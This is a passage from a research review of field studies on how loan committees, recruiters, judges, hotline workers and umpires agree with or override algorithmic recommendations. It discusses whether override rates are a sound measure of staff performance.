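| No decision reached | 11% | −4.6 points |
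| Referred to the regional manager | 4.8% | −2.3 points |
| Officer sent for more information | 6.3% | −1.7 points |
| Time spent per application | 4.7 minutes | +0.76 minutes |
| Default within 12 months (all issued loans) | 9.5% | −1.6 points |

The figures for referrals and requests for more information come from a separate calculation, so they do not add up exactly to the first row. The fall in requests is less certain than the fall in referrals.

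Committees spent 16% longer on each application when they had a score or expected one. The extra time could reflect distraction by a new number rather than more effort, so Paravisini and Schoar examined which discussions grew longer. There was no clear change among the quickest quarter of discussions, but the median discussion grew by 0.43 minutes and the 75th percentile by 0.66. Graphs of the results also show larger increases in both time and decisions reached for bigger loans. This suggests that committees were tackling cases they would otherwise have passed on, although a formal test of whether the effect varied with loan size was inconclusive.

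The results from committees that decided first are the most relevant to agreement measures. These committees reached a decision 3.9 points more often than usual before they saw the score and 5.2 points more often afterwards, so about 75% of the gain came while they had no more information than committees without a score. The 75% is rough because the trial was too small to distinguish 3.9 from 5.2 reliably.

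Those committees then had a chance to move towards the score, but they changed only 8 of their 523 first answers. In seven of the eight, they approved an application they had intended to refer to the regional manager. Of the 491 applications they had already approved or rejected, they changed their minds about only one, which they sent to the manager.

This is good evidence that people can work harder when they expect their answer to be compared with another, without adopting the other answer. The loan officers could not copy the score before they saw it, and they did not switch to it afterwards. The trial also gives no support to Aghion and Tirole's concern that supervision discourages people from investigating. In a comparison with other branches, the score predicted default as well during the trial as at other times, which suggests that loan officers were gathering information as carefully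 as before.

### Whether the loans were better

Making more decisions would be of little benefit if committees did so by ignoring what they knew about applicants. The randomised comparison does not show whether this happened, because its estimate of the effect on defaults is too imprecise. The best estimate is a fall of 1.6 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 2.3.

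Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores, and found that the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points and the average return on lending rose by 1.5 percentage points. Returns also varied less from loan to loan. The average risk score of borrowers did not change, so the improvement was larger than the model would have predicted. If committees had discarded their private information to agree with the scores, repayment should have worsened.

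This second comparison is weaker than the trial. It rests on only 16 branches, matched by their past lending, and the results for default and average return fall just short of conventional statistical significance. It is better evidence against serious harm from conformity than for a benefit.

The difference within branches disappeared over time, which is partly why the comparison between branches was necessary. In the first month, committees were 8 percentage points more likely to reach a decision when they had a score, but by the third month the gap was no longer detectable. Since the same committees handled all three groups, Paravisini and Schoar concluded that members had learned to work out the score from the file, and that the average effect of 4.6 points therefore understates the true effect.

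That conclusion complicates the evidence against conformity, because members who could predict the score could also adjust their first answer to match it, leaving them nothing to revise. Such adjustment is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the largest gain came in the first month, when members had the least practice at guessing. Some of the later first answers may still have anticipated the score.

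### Why the committees may have worked harder

No one's pay depended on the score. The first answers were not binding, and nobody outside the committee saw them. Something other than an appraisal therefore created the pressure, but Paravisini and Schoar say they cannot identify the exact mechanism.

One possible explanation is reputation among colleagues. In *The Incentive Effect of IT*, an earlier version of the study, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) suggested that a score makes it more embarrassing to refer an easy application to the boss, because everyone can see that it was easy. If so, an employer could get much of the benefit by displaying the score, without counting anything.

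The score may also have protected members from blame, since they could point to a number that had made a loan look reasonable if it later defaulted. That would help cautious committees to decide, but a similar motive makes people follow a recommendation against their own judgement. A third suggestion is that a visible score discouraged members from overstating the prospects of friends and relatives. Rejections did become more common once scores were available, but they remained very rare, and the bank issued about as many loans as before.

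Committee members also kept bonuses that rewarded repayment, so a member who abandoned a sound judgement in favour of the score risked losing money if the borrower defaulted. An agreement measure would reward members for abandoning such judgements. The trial therefore offers more support for combining a visible score with outcome-based pay than for rating staff on how far their decisions depart from the model's.

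BancaMia's lending also differs from a simple choice between "approve" and "decline". Officers screened applicants before the committee met, and committees without a score rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. The committees' main task was to choose how much to lend. The count of eight changed answers covers only changes in the type of action, so it excludes a committee that approved $1,000 and then cut the amount to $800 after seeing the score. The average amount approved was much the same before and after the score appeared, but increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

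### Better recommendations and less checking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that a more accurate recommendation can reduce effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview, using mathematical ability as the only criterion. He built the CVs from an international OECD survey that tested numeracy, so he knew the right answer for every candidate, including those the recruiters turned down. This avoided the problem of selective outcomes that makes lending difficult to study.

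Recruiters received recommendations that were perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, or received none. They knew how accurate their system was and had eight practice cases with feedback to get used to it. All received their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so they gained from agreeing with a recommendation only if it was right.

Dell'Acqua's theory is that people compare the effort of checking with the risk of leaving a mistake uncorrected. Suppose that checking a CV thoroughly always reveals the right answer, but is as unpleasant to the recruiter as a 20% chance of being wrong. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the risk of error is 25%, so she checks and gets every case right. With one that is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so she accepts the recommendation and gets 15% of cases wrong. She is behaving sensibly from her own point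 of view, but her employer gets worse decisions from the better system. (Checking is never perfect in practice, and Dell'Acqua expects the same tension to remain when it is not.)

The results were consistent with this. Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each CV than those with the 85% system and followed its recommendations less often. They also made better assessments. The difference in assessment quality was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in the number of correct decisions was in the same direction but less certain. Recruiters did better with any of the three systems than with no recommendation, and they did best with perfect recommendations, even though they sometimes ignored them.

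Recruiters who described themselves as experienced did better than less experienced ones with the 75% system, but worse with the 85% or the perfect one. They were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped only when there were enough errors to find. An employer with a very accurate model could therefore get worse decisions by relying on experienced staff to second-guess it.

BancaMia's committees spent more time when they had a score, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time when they had better recommendations. These findings are partly compatible, because recruiters with the 75% system also spent longer on each CV than those with no system. An imperfect recommendation can therefore prompt people to look harder, while very good recommendations have the opposite effect. The tasks also differed. A recruiter working alone could accept the recommended answer with one click, but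 a committee that saw a default risk of 15% still had to agree on how much to lend.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters reduced their effort even though he was paying them for accuracy. A high agreement rate can therefore develop without any pressure to agree, because the model is good. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but he did not vary the bonus to test this.

### Making it easier to depart from a model

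Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to changing the effort an override takes. They worked with Credit2B, a platform that advises suppliers on how much credit to allow business customers who pay after delivery. Each month it recommends a credit line for each customer, using a neural network trained to predict late payment. The average supplier on the platform has more than 7,000 customers, so most suppliers cannot investigate each one.

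The suppliers' employers limited how far staff could depart from the recommendation. Some required strict compliance, while others allowed small departures or required a senior manager's approval for larger ones. Staff also commonly needed the platform's report to document a loan, so overrides took extra time and paperwork even if nobody was counting them.

At the end of November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit line. The platform told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. Moving the slider also changed the report, so a supplier could depart from the model and still have a report for the file that matched their decision. The suppliers did not know that they were part of an experiment.

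Departures from the model's recommendation rose by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Total lending did not change detectably, so suppliers mostly moved credit from some customers to others, making many small reductions and fewer large increases. Staff may therefore have been holding back favourable information in particular, which fits the prediction that a flat charge on overrides discourages approvals against a "decline" recommendation before it discourages refusals.

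Late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider, and these suppliers also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The improvement came almost entirely from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference to late payment by public companies or by private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model already reflected what staff knew about these more visible customers.

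Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made payment worse. Orders also rose by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for the others, although the data could not show whether the orders came from the customers who had received more credit. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payment in return for sales, but the model was trained only to predict late payment. An agreement measure based on it would have counted those decisions as mistakes, even if they increased profits. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports that the slider had stronger effects in competitive markets, and lists both the larger increase in orders and the reduction in credit risk.

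These findings support giving staff some discretion, with a few reservations. Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months and counted any late payment as a default, which is a much milder definition than is usual in lending. The platform did not record movements of the slider, so they inferred them from the amounts suppliers lent. They had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they chose the groups based on earlier theory and checked them with a statistical method designed to find differences between groups. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

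The slider reduced paperwork, but it also came with an email, a webinar and a banner encouraging people to use it. Some of its effect may have come from the invitation to think about private information. An employer that dropped an agreement target without announcing it might see a smaller change.

### When discretion helps and when it hurts

The clearest evidence against broad discretion comes from a randomised experiment on car loans. Jansen and colleagues found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm did better on riskier and more complex loans, which lenders often give to a person because they seem to need judgement. Its advantage was also larger around underwriting thresholds where staff had more opportunity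 to pursue their own interests.

This does not directly contradict the Credit2B results. The car-loan experiment compared an underwriter with a machine, while the slider let a person adjust a machine's recommendation. The suppliers also traded with their customers regularly and could learn things from orders and conversations that would not be in a credit file. Complexity alone does not give staff private information, and it may just give them more opportunities to make mistakes.

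An experiment in medicine supports the same distinction between facing a difficult case and knowing something extra about it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied what information professional radiologists could see. A model's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the model lacked did. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in records from a small-business lender, though without randomisation.

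Staff with discretion still have to use it in the right cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this in a field experiment with people who evaluated loan applications alongside an algorithm that was already very accurate. The researchers varied whether the evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Lu described the results in Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

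The explanations improved evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm without making them much more frequent. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons were more likely to override it when those reasons seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case, and these overrides tended to improve the decision. The process wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants, and approvals that ended in default did not rise significantly. Lu also reports that too much disagreement made decisions worse, and that simply following the algorithm was sensible in most cases.

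This experiment resembles the 1,000-case example, in which B and C override equally often but only B improves on the model. One change to the screen made people's overrides somewhat more like B's and less like C's, while the override rate stayed roughly the same. A target for that rate might have discouraged some of the corrections that made the explanations worthwhile.

### A trial of agreement itself

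Researchers have begun to recruit working lenders for experiments on how best to present recommendations. One trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) involves 200 to 300 loan officers, processors and underwriters. Some of them receive AI thresholds tailored to their earlier decisions, and the main measure is whether each decision to approve or deny a loan was correct. The trial tests a way of presenting recommendations, so it would not show what happens when a manager rewards staff for agreeing with them.

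BancaMia's design could test this with a modest addition. The bank would turn each score into a recommended loan amount and ask every committee to record its own amount before seeing the recommendation. In a random half of branches, members' appraisals would also take into account how far the final amount was from the recommendation. Assigning whole branches would matter because committees carried what they learned from one group of applications to the next.

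If committees in the appraised branches revised their loan amounts after seeing the recommendation more often than committees in the other branches, the appraisal would have caused the difference, because the recommendation would give both groups the same information. Repayment records would then help to show whether the revisions were improvements. They would be more useful for judging loan amounts than refusals, because most applicants would still receive a loan of some size.

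The trial would also test whether scoring staff on figures they enter before seeing the recommendation prevents copying. BancaMia's committees apparently learned to predict the score within two months, even though they had nothing to gain by matching it. Staff whose appraisals were at stake might learn faster, and then enter the number they expected the model to produce.

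## Records from deployed systems: how often staff disagree and how often they are right

Employers and courts that have used a model for years hold records of thousands of overrides, far more than any trial has produced. Researchers have used some of these records to study whether the overrides were right. The records below come from hiring, bail, child protection and tennis rather than lending or insurance, so how far each result applies depends on how closely the work resembles an underwriter's or a claims reviewer's.

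### Hiring managers who overrule a test

The best support for measuring agreement comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm scored their answers green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

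Turnover was these firms' main worry. The median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

Among 445 managers, those who overrode the hiring test at a rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The comparison is between managers at the same location, and the result held when the researchers accounted for differences in applicants' scores. If managers overrode the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer, so many of the overrides must have come from bias or mistakes.

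Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who often overrode the recommendations were hiring people who left sooner but produced more, which might have been a sensible trade. This finding comes from the six firms that had figures for output per hour.

The firms' data have the problem of selective outcomes, because nobody learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later allow a partial check. When a manager had hired a red applicant ahead of them, the green and yellow applicants who joined later stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red one. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The check leaves out applicants whom the firm never hired, and they may have been weaker than those it hired later.

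The records also omit job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would be wrongly counted as an override. The main result held when the researchers kept only the months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes it less likely that rejected offers explain the result. However, discretion was not randomly assigned. These managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

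Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel showing that a firm in this position may do best to cap the number of overrides. A cap is close to an agreement target, and these results are a good reason to take the idea seriously. In their own model, however, a manager overrides more often either because he is biased or because he has good private information, and a cap restrains him either way. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits could be bad for managers with valuable information, and also suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires or tying pay more closely to performance.

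### Bail judges at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges' differing views on how many defendants to release would not affect the comparison. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the rate would have been 14% had the judge instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's choices raised it by three percentage points.

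The 14% is hard to calculate because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which matched judges with defendants more or less at random within a given shift and period. The judges therefore saw a similar mix of cases, but their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. If a judge released almost everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's cases show roughly how the whole group behaves when free. No judge released everyone, so the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to 100%.

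The result depends heavily on that line. Without it, the detained defendants might all have offended or might all have behaved, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. This court released 83% of defendants, so the line had to be extended only a short way. A lender that assigned applications to underwriters at random could use the same method, but if it approved only half its applicants, it would have to extrapolate much further.

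On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

Judges set money bail, which the algorithm never recommended, in about 47% of cases, and the researchers counted defendants who did not pay as detained. Some apparent overrides may therefore reflect a defendant's finances more than the judge's view of the risk. The results were similar when the researchers classified release in other ways.

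The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done so by using information it did not have. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever they added to the record improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests they were mostly adding noise.

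The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Such cases had little effect on the better judges' decisions. An underwriter who turns cautious the week after a large default would make the same mistake, and measuring how often she agrees with the algorithm would restrain her.

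### Child-protection calls with the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a model to help staff on its child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. It scores each call from 1 to 20 using government records about the family. If the model puts a child in the top three bands for risk of removal from home, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

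The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study overrides in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A later paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, extends the analysis and covers 10,946 calls after the model's introduction and 12,680 before it.

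An accident like this separates the effect of the score from the effect of the facts behind it. Normally, when a worker investigates a call with a high score, she may be following the score or reacting to the same facts that raised it. Suppose a family's history should produce a score of 17, but the screen shows 9 because the history failed to load. A worker who relies on the score will treat the call as a 9, while one who opens the records, which remained correct and available to staff, will see the history.

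Workers relied on more than the score on the screen when deciding which calls to investigate. When the score understated the risk, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for calls with the same true score and no error. These investigations led more often to services for the family or a reopened case, so the extra attention seems to have been justified. When the score overstated the risk, workers investigated slightly more often, and the investigations were no less likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

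The fault did not affect calls at random. Calls with understated scores were probably riskier than others with the same true score, so the 70% figure does not measure how well staff corrected the error. It does rule out that they were copying the score on the screen. Investigation results are also an imperfect standard of correctness, because they exist only for calls that staff chose to investigate, and because the county itself decided whom to help.

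Staff may have shown deference or automation bias when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The fault wrongly triggered this requirement for some calls, and staff investigated those calls more often than similar calls without it. Fewer of these investigations seemed warranted. Only 41 calls were affected, too few for a firm conclusion, but the approval rule is the closest thing in these records to a penalty for disagreeing. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported that staff resisted wrong scores even when they needed approval to do so. The later analysis is more cautious on this point and better supported.

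After the county introduced the model, the share of investigated calls that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led to a reopened case rose from 11% to 16%. The staff's record therefore doesn't show that the county would have done better without the model. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that two features of the hotline may have helped staff catch errors: they could look at the underlying records, and many had learned the job before there was a score. A reviewer who sees only the model's output, or who has never assessed a case without it, would lack those advantages.

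Discretion also affected racial gaps. With staff using the model, the county investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If it had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, while the better judges generally narrowed it. A lender therefore can't assume that either more or fewer overrides will make decisions fairer.

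### What a recommendation adds to a score

Few records allow researchers to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score behind it, because most organisations introduce both at once. Kentucky is an exception. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the state has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976 but added a recommendation only in June 2011. It began recommending that judges set no money bail for anyone whose risk was low or moderate, but did not change how it calculated risk.

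Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the state introduced no recommendation. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, for the defendants with a recommendation. Judges already had access to the risk level, so their decisions should hardly have changed if they had used the recommendation only as information about risk.

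Part of that rise occurred because the new law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, so any difference in how judges treated the two groups must come from the label. She concluded that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

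Her explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation, which her model represents as a smaller personal penalty. A judge who releases someone without bail looks bad if the person commits a crime, but less bad if the state recommended the release. An underwriter could feel the same relief when an algorithm recommends approving a loan, because a default would then be blamed partly on the algorithm. The results don't prove that blame was the reason, however. The legislature made this recommendation, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should. The data also cover less than three months before the change.

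Throughout, judges could override the recommendation just by giving a reason of a few words by telephone, such as "flight risk". According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Pressure on judges can raise agreement without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before an election, then returned to normal soon after. Rates of misconduct among defendants barely changed. The judges may have been trying to look tough rather than to agree with the algorithm, but if agreement were used to measure performance, they would have appeared to improve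 either way.

### Tennis officials under machine review

In sport, a machine can check an official's decision afterwards. Since March 2006, players at many top tennis tournaments have been able to challenge a line call, which is then decided by Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. Tournaments already used Hawk-Eye for broadcasts before then, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, could measure umpires' accuracy before and after challenges began.

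Umpires' mistake rate fell by 8% (1.1 percentage points) for balls within 100 mm of the line. But it rose by 34% (8.5 percentage points) for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, because umpires had started calling more of the closest balls in. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reports that umpires also made more mistakes on close serves.

The shift makes sense because a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than a wrong "in" call when a player successfully challenges it. The "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of angry players and a noisy crowd. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires gave wrong "out" calls 37% more weight once challenges began.

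Checking could have a similar effect at a lender, where a bad loan is more visible than a mistaken refusal. Overall accuracy could rise even as the lender turns down more creditworthy applicants.

The tennis tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during these years, so the pressure on them came from being corrected in public rather than from appraisals. Baseball umpires also work with machine assistance in some settings. Almog and colleagues cite Cho (2023), which focuses on how those umpires' skills develop.

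Hawk-Eye measures where a ball has landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm, and umpires have no obvious private information about the bounce. When an umpire and Hawk-Eye disagree, the umpire is almost certainly wrong, so the rate of agreement is very nearly a rate of accuracy. This is not true of a credit or care model, which predicts something that has not happened yet from a file that may leave out important facts. When an underwriter approves an applicant with a 12% predicted risk of default, no comparable measurement can show that she was mistaken.

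If a machine can measure the right answer this well, an employer may not need a person to make the decision. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. Replacing people has its own risks. AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (2025) reports that someone accidentally switched the system off for three points on Centre Court, and a ball that had clearly landed out went uncalled.

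The online fashion retailer Zalando is closer to a lender's position, because its staff know things that its algorithm does not. Its category managers can suggest discounts based on their knowledge of fashion trends. Almog and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Huelden and colleagues, which found that the managers' bad interventions cancelled out the gains from their good ones. The study also found that the company could recover those gains by using an algorithm to identify and block only the interventions likely to go wrong. Limiting the total number of interventions would have cut good ones as well.

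### Why override rates are hard to compare

The definition of disagreement varies across the four systems with usable figures. The last column shows how often the decisions staff made before they could see recommendations differed from what the system would have recommended.

| System and period | What counts as an override | Override rate | Before recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic US city, October 2016 to March 2020 (Angelova and colleagues) | Detention after "release", or release after "detain" | 18% | – |
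| Bail in Kentucky, June 2011 to June 2013 (Albright) | Money bail or detention for a low- or moderate-risk defendant | About 54% | 69% |
| Child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, August 2016 to December 2017 (Fogliato and colleagues) | No investigation of a call that qualified for the supervisor-approval rule | 23% | 35% |
| Hiring at 15 firms, study of 2015 revised in 2017 (Hoffman and colleagues) | Hiring a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one goes unhired, as a share of the maximum possible | 22% | – |

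The Kentucky figure is approximate because it comes from adding Albright's estimated 15-point effect to the earlier rate of lenient decisions. The Allegheny figure uses the scores the model should have produced, so it includes some calls where the software fault hid the approval requirement.

The hiring rate looks similar to the hotline's but measures something else. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. One hire in four went against the test, which most people would call an override rate of 25%. Hoffman and colleagues count the greens who were passed over for the yellow, which gives two. They then divide by the largest possible count, which is 20 (four yellows hired ahead of all five greens), to get a rate of 10%.

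The overall override rate depends on the mix of recommendations. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Their overall rate was only 18% because the algorithm recommended detention in 16% of cases. If it had recommended detention in half of cases and the judges had overridden each type of recommendation at the same rate, the overall rate would have been 33%. A lender's override rate could change in the same way if it loosened its cut-off, even if no underwriter behaved differently.

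Staff may also agree with a model by coincidence. Before Allegheny County introduced its model, workers already investigated 65% of the calls that the model would have placed under the approval rule. Afterwards, they investigated 77% of such calls. The later figure alone would overstate the model's influence, because staff would mostly have made the same decisions without it.

A useless model can have a low override rate if its recommendations happen to match what staff would have decided anyway. Suppose underwriters working alone would approve 950 of every 1,000 applicants, and a lender gives them a model that recommends "approve" for everybody. The model provides no information and the underwriters ignore it, but the override rate is still only 5%. An excellent model that underwriters rightly trust could produce the same rate, and so could a poor one that they are afraid to contradict.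 A low override rate alone is therefore not evidence that the model is good or that staff defer to it.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation against money bail, but judges had been deciding against money bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that the cutoff for the recommendation would have had to be a risk score of 4 instead of 14 to match the judges' existing practice. Many of the overrides therefore reflected a disagreement with the state about how lenient to be, rather than about how risky a particular defendant was. Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations, but the recommendations still changed their decisions in about 15 of every 100 cases.

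## Interviews and workplace studies: judgement, confidence and skill

Override records leave out the disagreements that staff never acted on, so researchers have also talked to staff and watched them work.

Staff may keep a disagreement to themselves, change the data to get the recommendation they want, lose confidence in their own reading of a case, or lose the skill to read it. An employer needs to know which is happening because staff who are only keeping quiet could use their judgement again as soon as it stopped counting overrides, but that change would not restore lost skill.

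### Disagreements that staff keep to themselves

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the pressure over override rates at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. The study drew on interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors, and on observation of 11 of the 13 at work. A screener recommends whether to investigate a call, and a supervisor decides. An algorithmic risk score of 18 or more out of 20 made an investigation "mandatory", but supervisors could override this through a separate process and by giving written reasons.

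Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode these mandatory recommendations. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had exceeded it in some months. Some said they sometimes agreed with the model against their own judgement. One described cases where a family's history produced a high score although the new allegation was minor and raised no safety concern. Screeners would ask whether they had to assign such a case, and this worker would talk it through with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

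Former naviHealth employees have also described its explicit numerical target as a source of pressure, but the county had not told these workers of any such target. Managers can therefore create something like an agreement measure just by discussing the override count regularly.

The pressure may also affect cases that nobody counts. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. While being observed, however, the same screener switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. People's own estimates of how much a model influences them may therefore be too low.

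Some staff agreed with the model to avoid extra work. Its designers had meant the written reasons to make staff stop and think, but workers found them tedious. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the requirement added the same burden to every override. It applied only to decisions not to investigate, so it would push supervisors towards investigating more families. One supervisor said that investigators sometimes complained about high-scoring cases the supervisor had felt pressured to assign against their own judgement. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions because investigators never see the score. The complaints created pressure to investigate fewer families, and the same supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 to spare the investigators.

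The county also intended the written reasons to serve as feedback on the model. Workers said they often got no reply, or a reply explaining why the score was right, and some gave up. They also discussed the model's faults with colleagues less than before, and believed they had become less likely to disagree with it. When staff stop reporting a recurring fault, their employer has no record of it.

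These accounts show that some staff deferred, but not how often. They come from 13 people in one office, about five years after the county introduced the model. The workers believed they now disagreed with the model less, which could reflect pressure, familiarity or improvements to the model, which since 2018 had taken account of the type of allegation.

The accounts also do not show that deferring to the model made decisions worse. The model predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home within two years, while most of the workers were looking for immediate danger. A worker's judgement and the model's prediction could therefore differ for the same child and both be correct. Some workers objected to using a two-year prediction at all.

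In a review of research on the model, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) acknowledged that some screeners felt pressured, but concluded that the county had used the model prudently and that supervisors regularly overrode it. It cited a study published in 2018 in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory recommendations. This shows that supervisors could disagree with the model, but the study is too early to show whether overrides later fell. Monthly override rates from before and after the meetings began would be better evidence.

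### Changing the data instead

Loan consultants at a German bank could not override the model. In 2019, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler interviewed 39 of the consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending system for *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). The system decides on loans of up to $100,000 to private customers and sets the terms. Consultants enter the customer's details and pass on the result. They could change or ignore the recommendations of the supplier's earlier tool, but the version launched in 2017 removed that option.

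This shows what staff may do when they disagree but have no permitted way to act on their disagreement. It does not measure agreement, because the consultants no longer made a decision that could be scored.

Some experienced consultants changed the data. The system tended to reject people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it did not check the length of stay consultants entered. One consultant said changing one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. Another said consultants might do this simply because a customer seemed nice, and perhaps also to regain some of their old influence.

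The supplier's former chief executive confirmed the practice. The supplier could see when a consultant edited the entries after a rejection, though some of these edits corrected honest mistakes. It tolerated some manipulation but used software to detect patterns, and acted when it found a cluster in one branch. The consultants and the supplier both described the practice, so the evidence for it is good. Strich and colleagues do not report how many applications consultants altered or whether those borrowers repaid.

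An agreement measure would not detect this kind of manipulation. Suppose a model recommends "decline" for an applicant whom an underwriter trusts. If she approves the loan openly, the lender records an override and can ask for her reasons. But if she first changes the length of stay so that the model recommends "approve", her agreement score stays perfect, the file contains a false statement, and nobody learns that she thought the model was too strict. If the lender later uses that file to update the model, the false figure will also become part of the training data.

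Allegheny County told workers little about how its model worked because the designers feared similar manipulation. Workers experimented anyway, for example by calculating a score without one family member, then adding that person and running it again. They also guessed scores as a game, and their guesses were often accurate. Kawakami and colleagues describe the experiments as attempts to understand the model, and note that workers could not change the inputs much without making the case records less accurate.

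One worker came closer to influencing the result. When choosing categories for an allegation, the worker avoided going "super crazy" if the choice might raise the score unfairly. This is harder to detect than entering a false length of stay, because several categories may be defensible, and harder to condemn, because the worker may have been correcting for a real weakness in the model.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

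Evidence that staff lose confidence in their own reading of a case is much weaker. In both workplaces, experienced staff complained mainly about losing authority. Loan consultants described themselves as data entry assistants, and felt less respected now that people could do the job after a short course. One said the change was "not really great for my self-esteem". But the consultants still insisted they could advise customers better than the system or their new colleagues. The hotline workers who followed high scores under pressure still thought those scores were wrong.

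Neither study followed the same people's confidence over time, so both could have missed a gradual loss. The interviews mostly show people who had lost influence over decisions but still trusted their own judgement.

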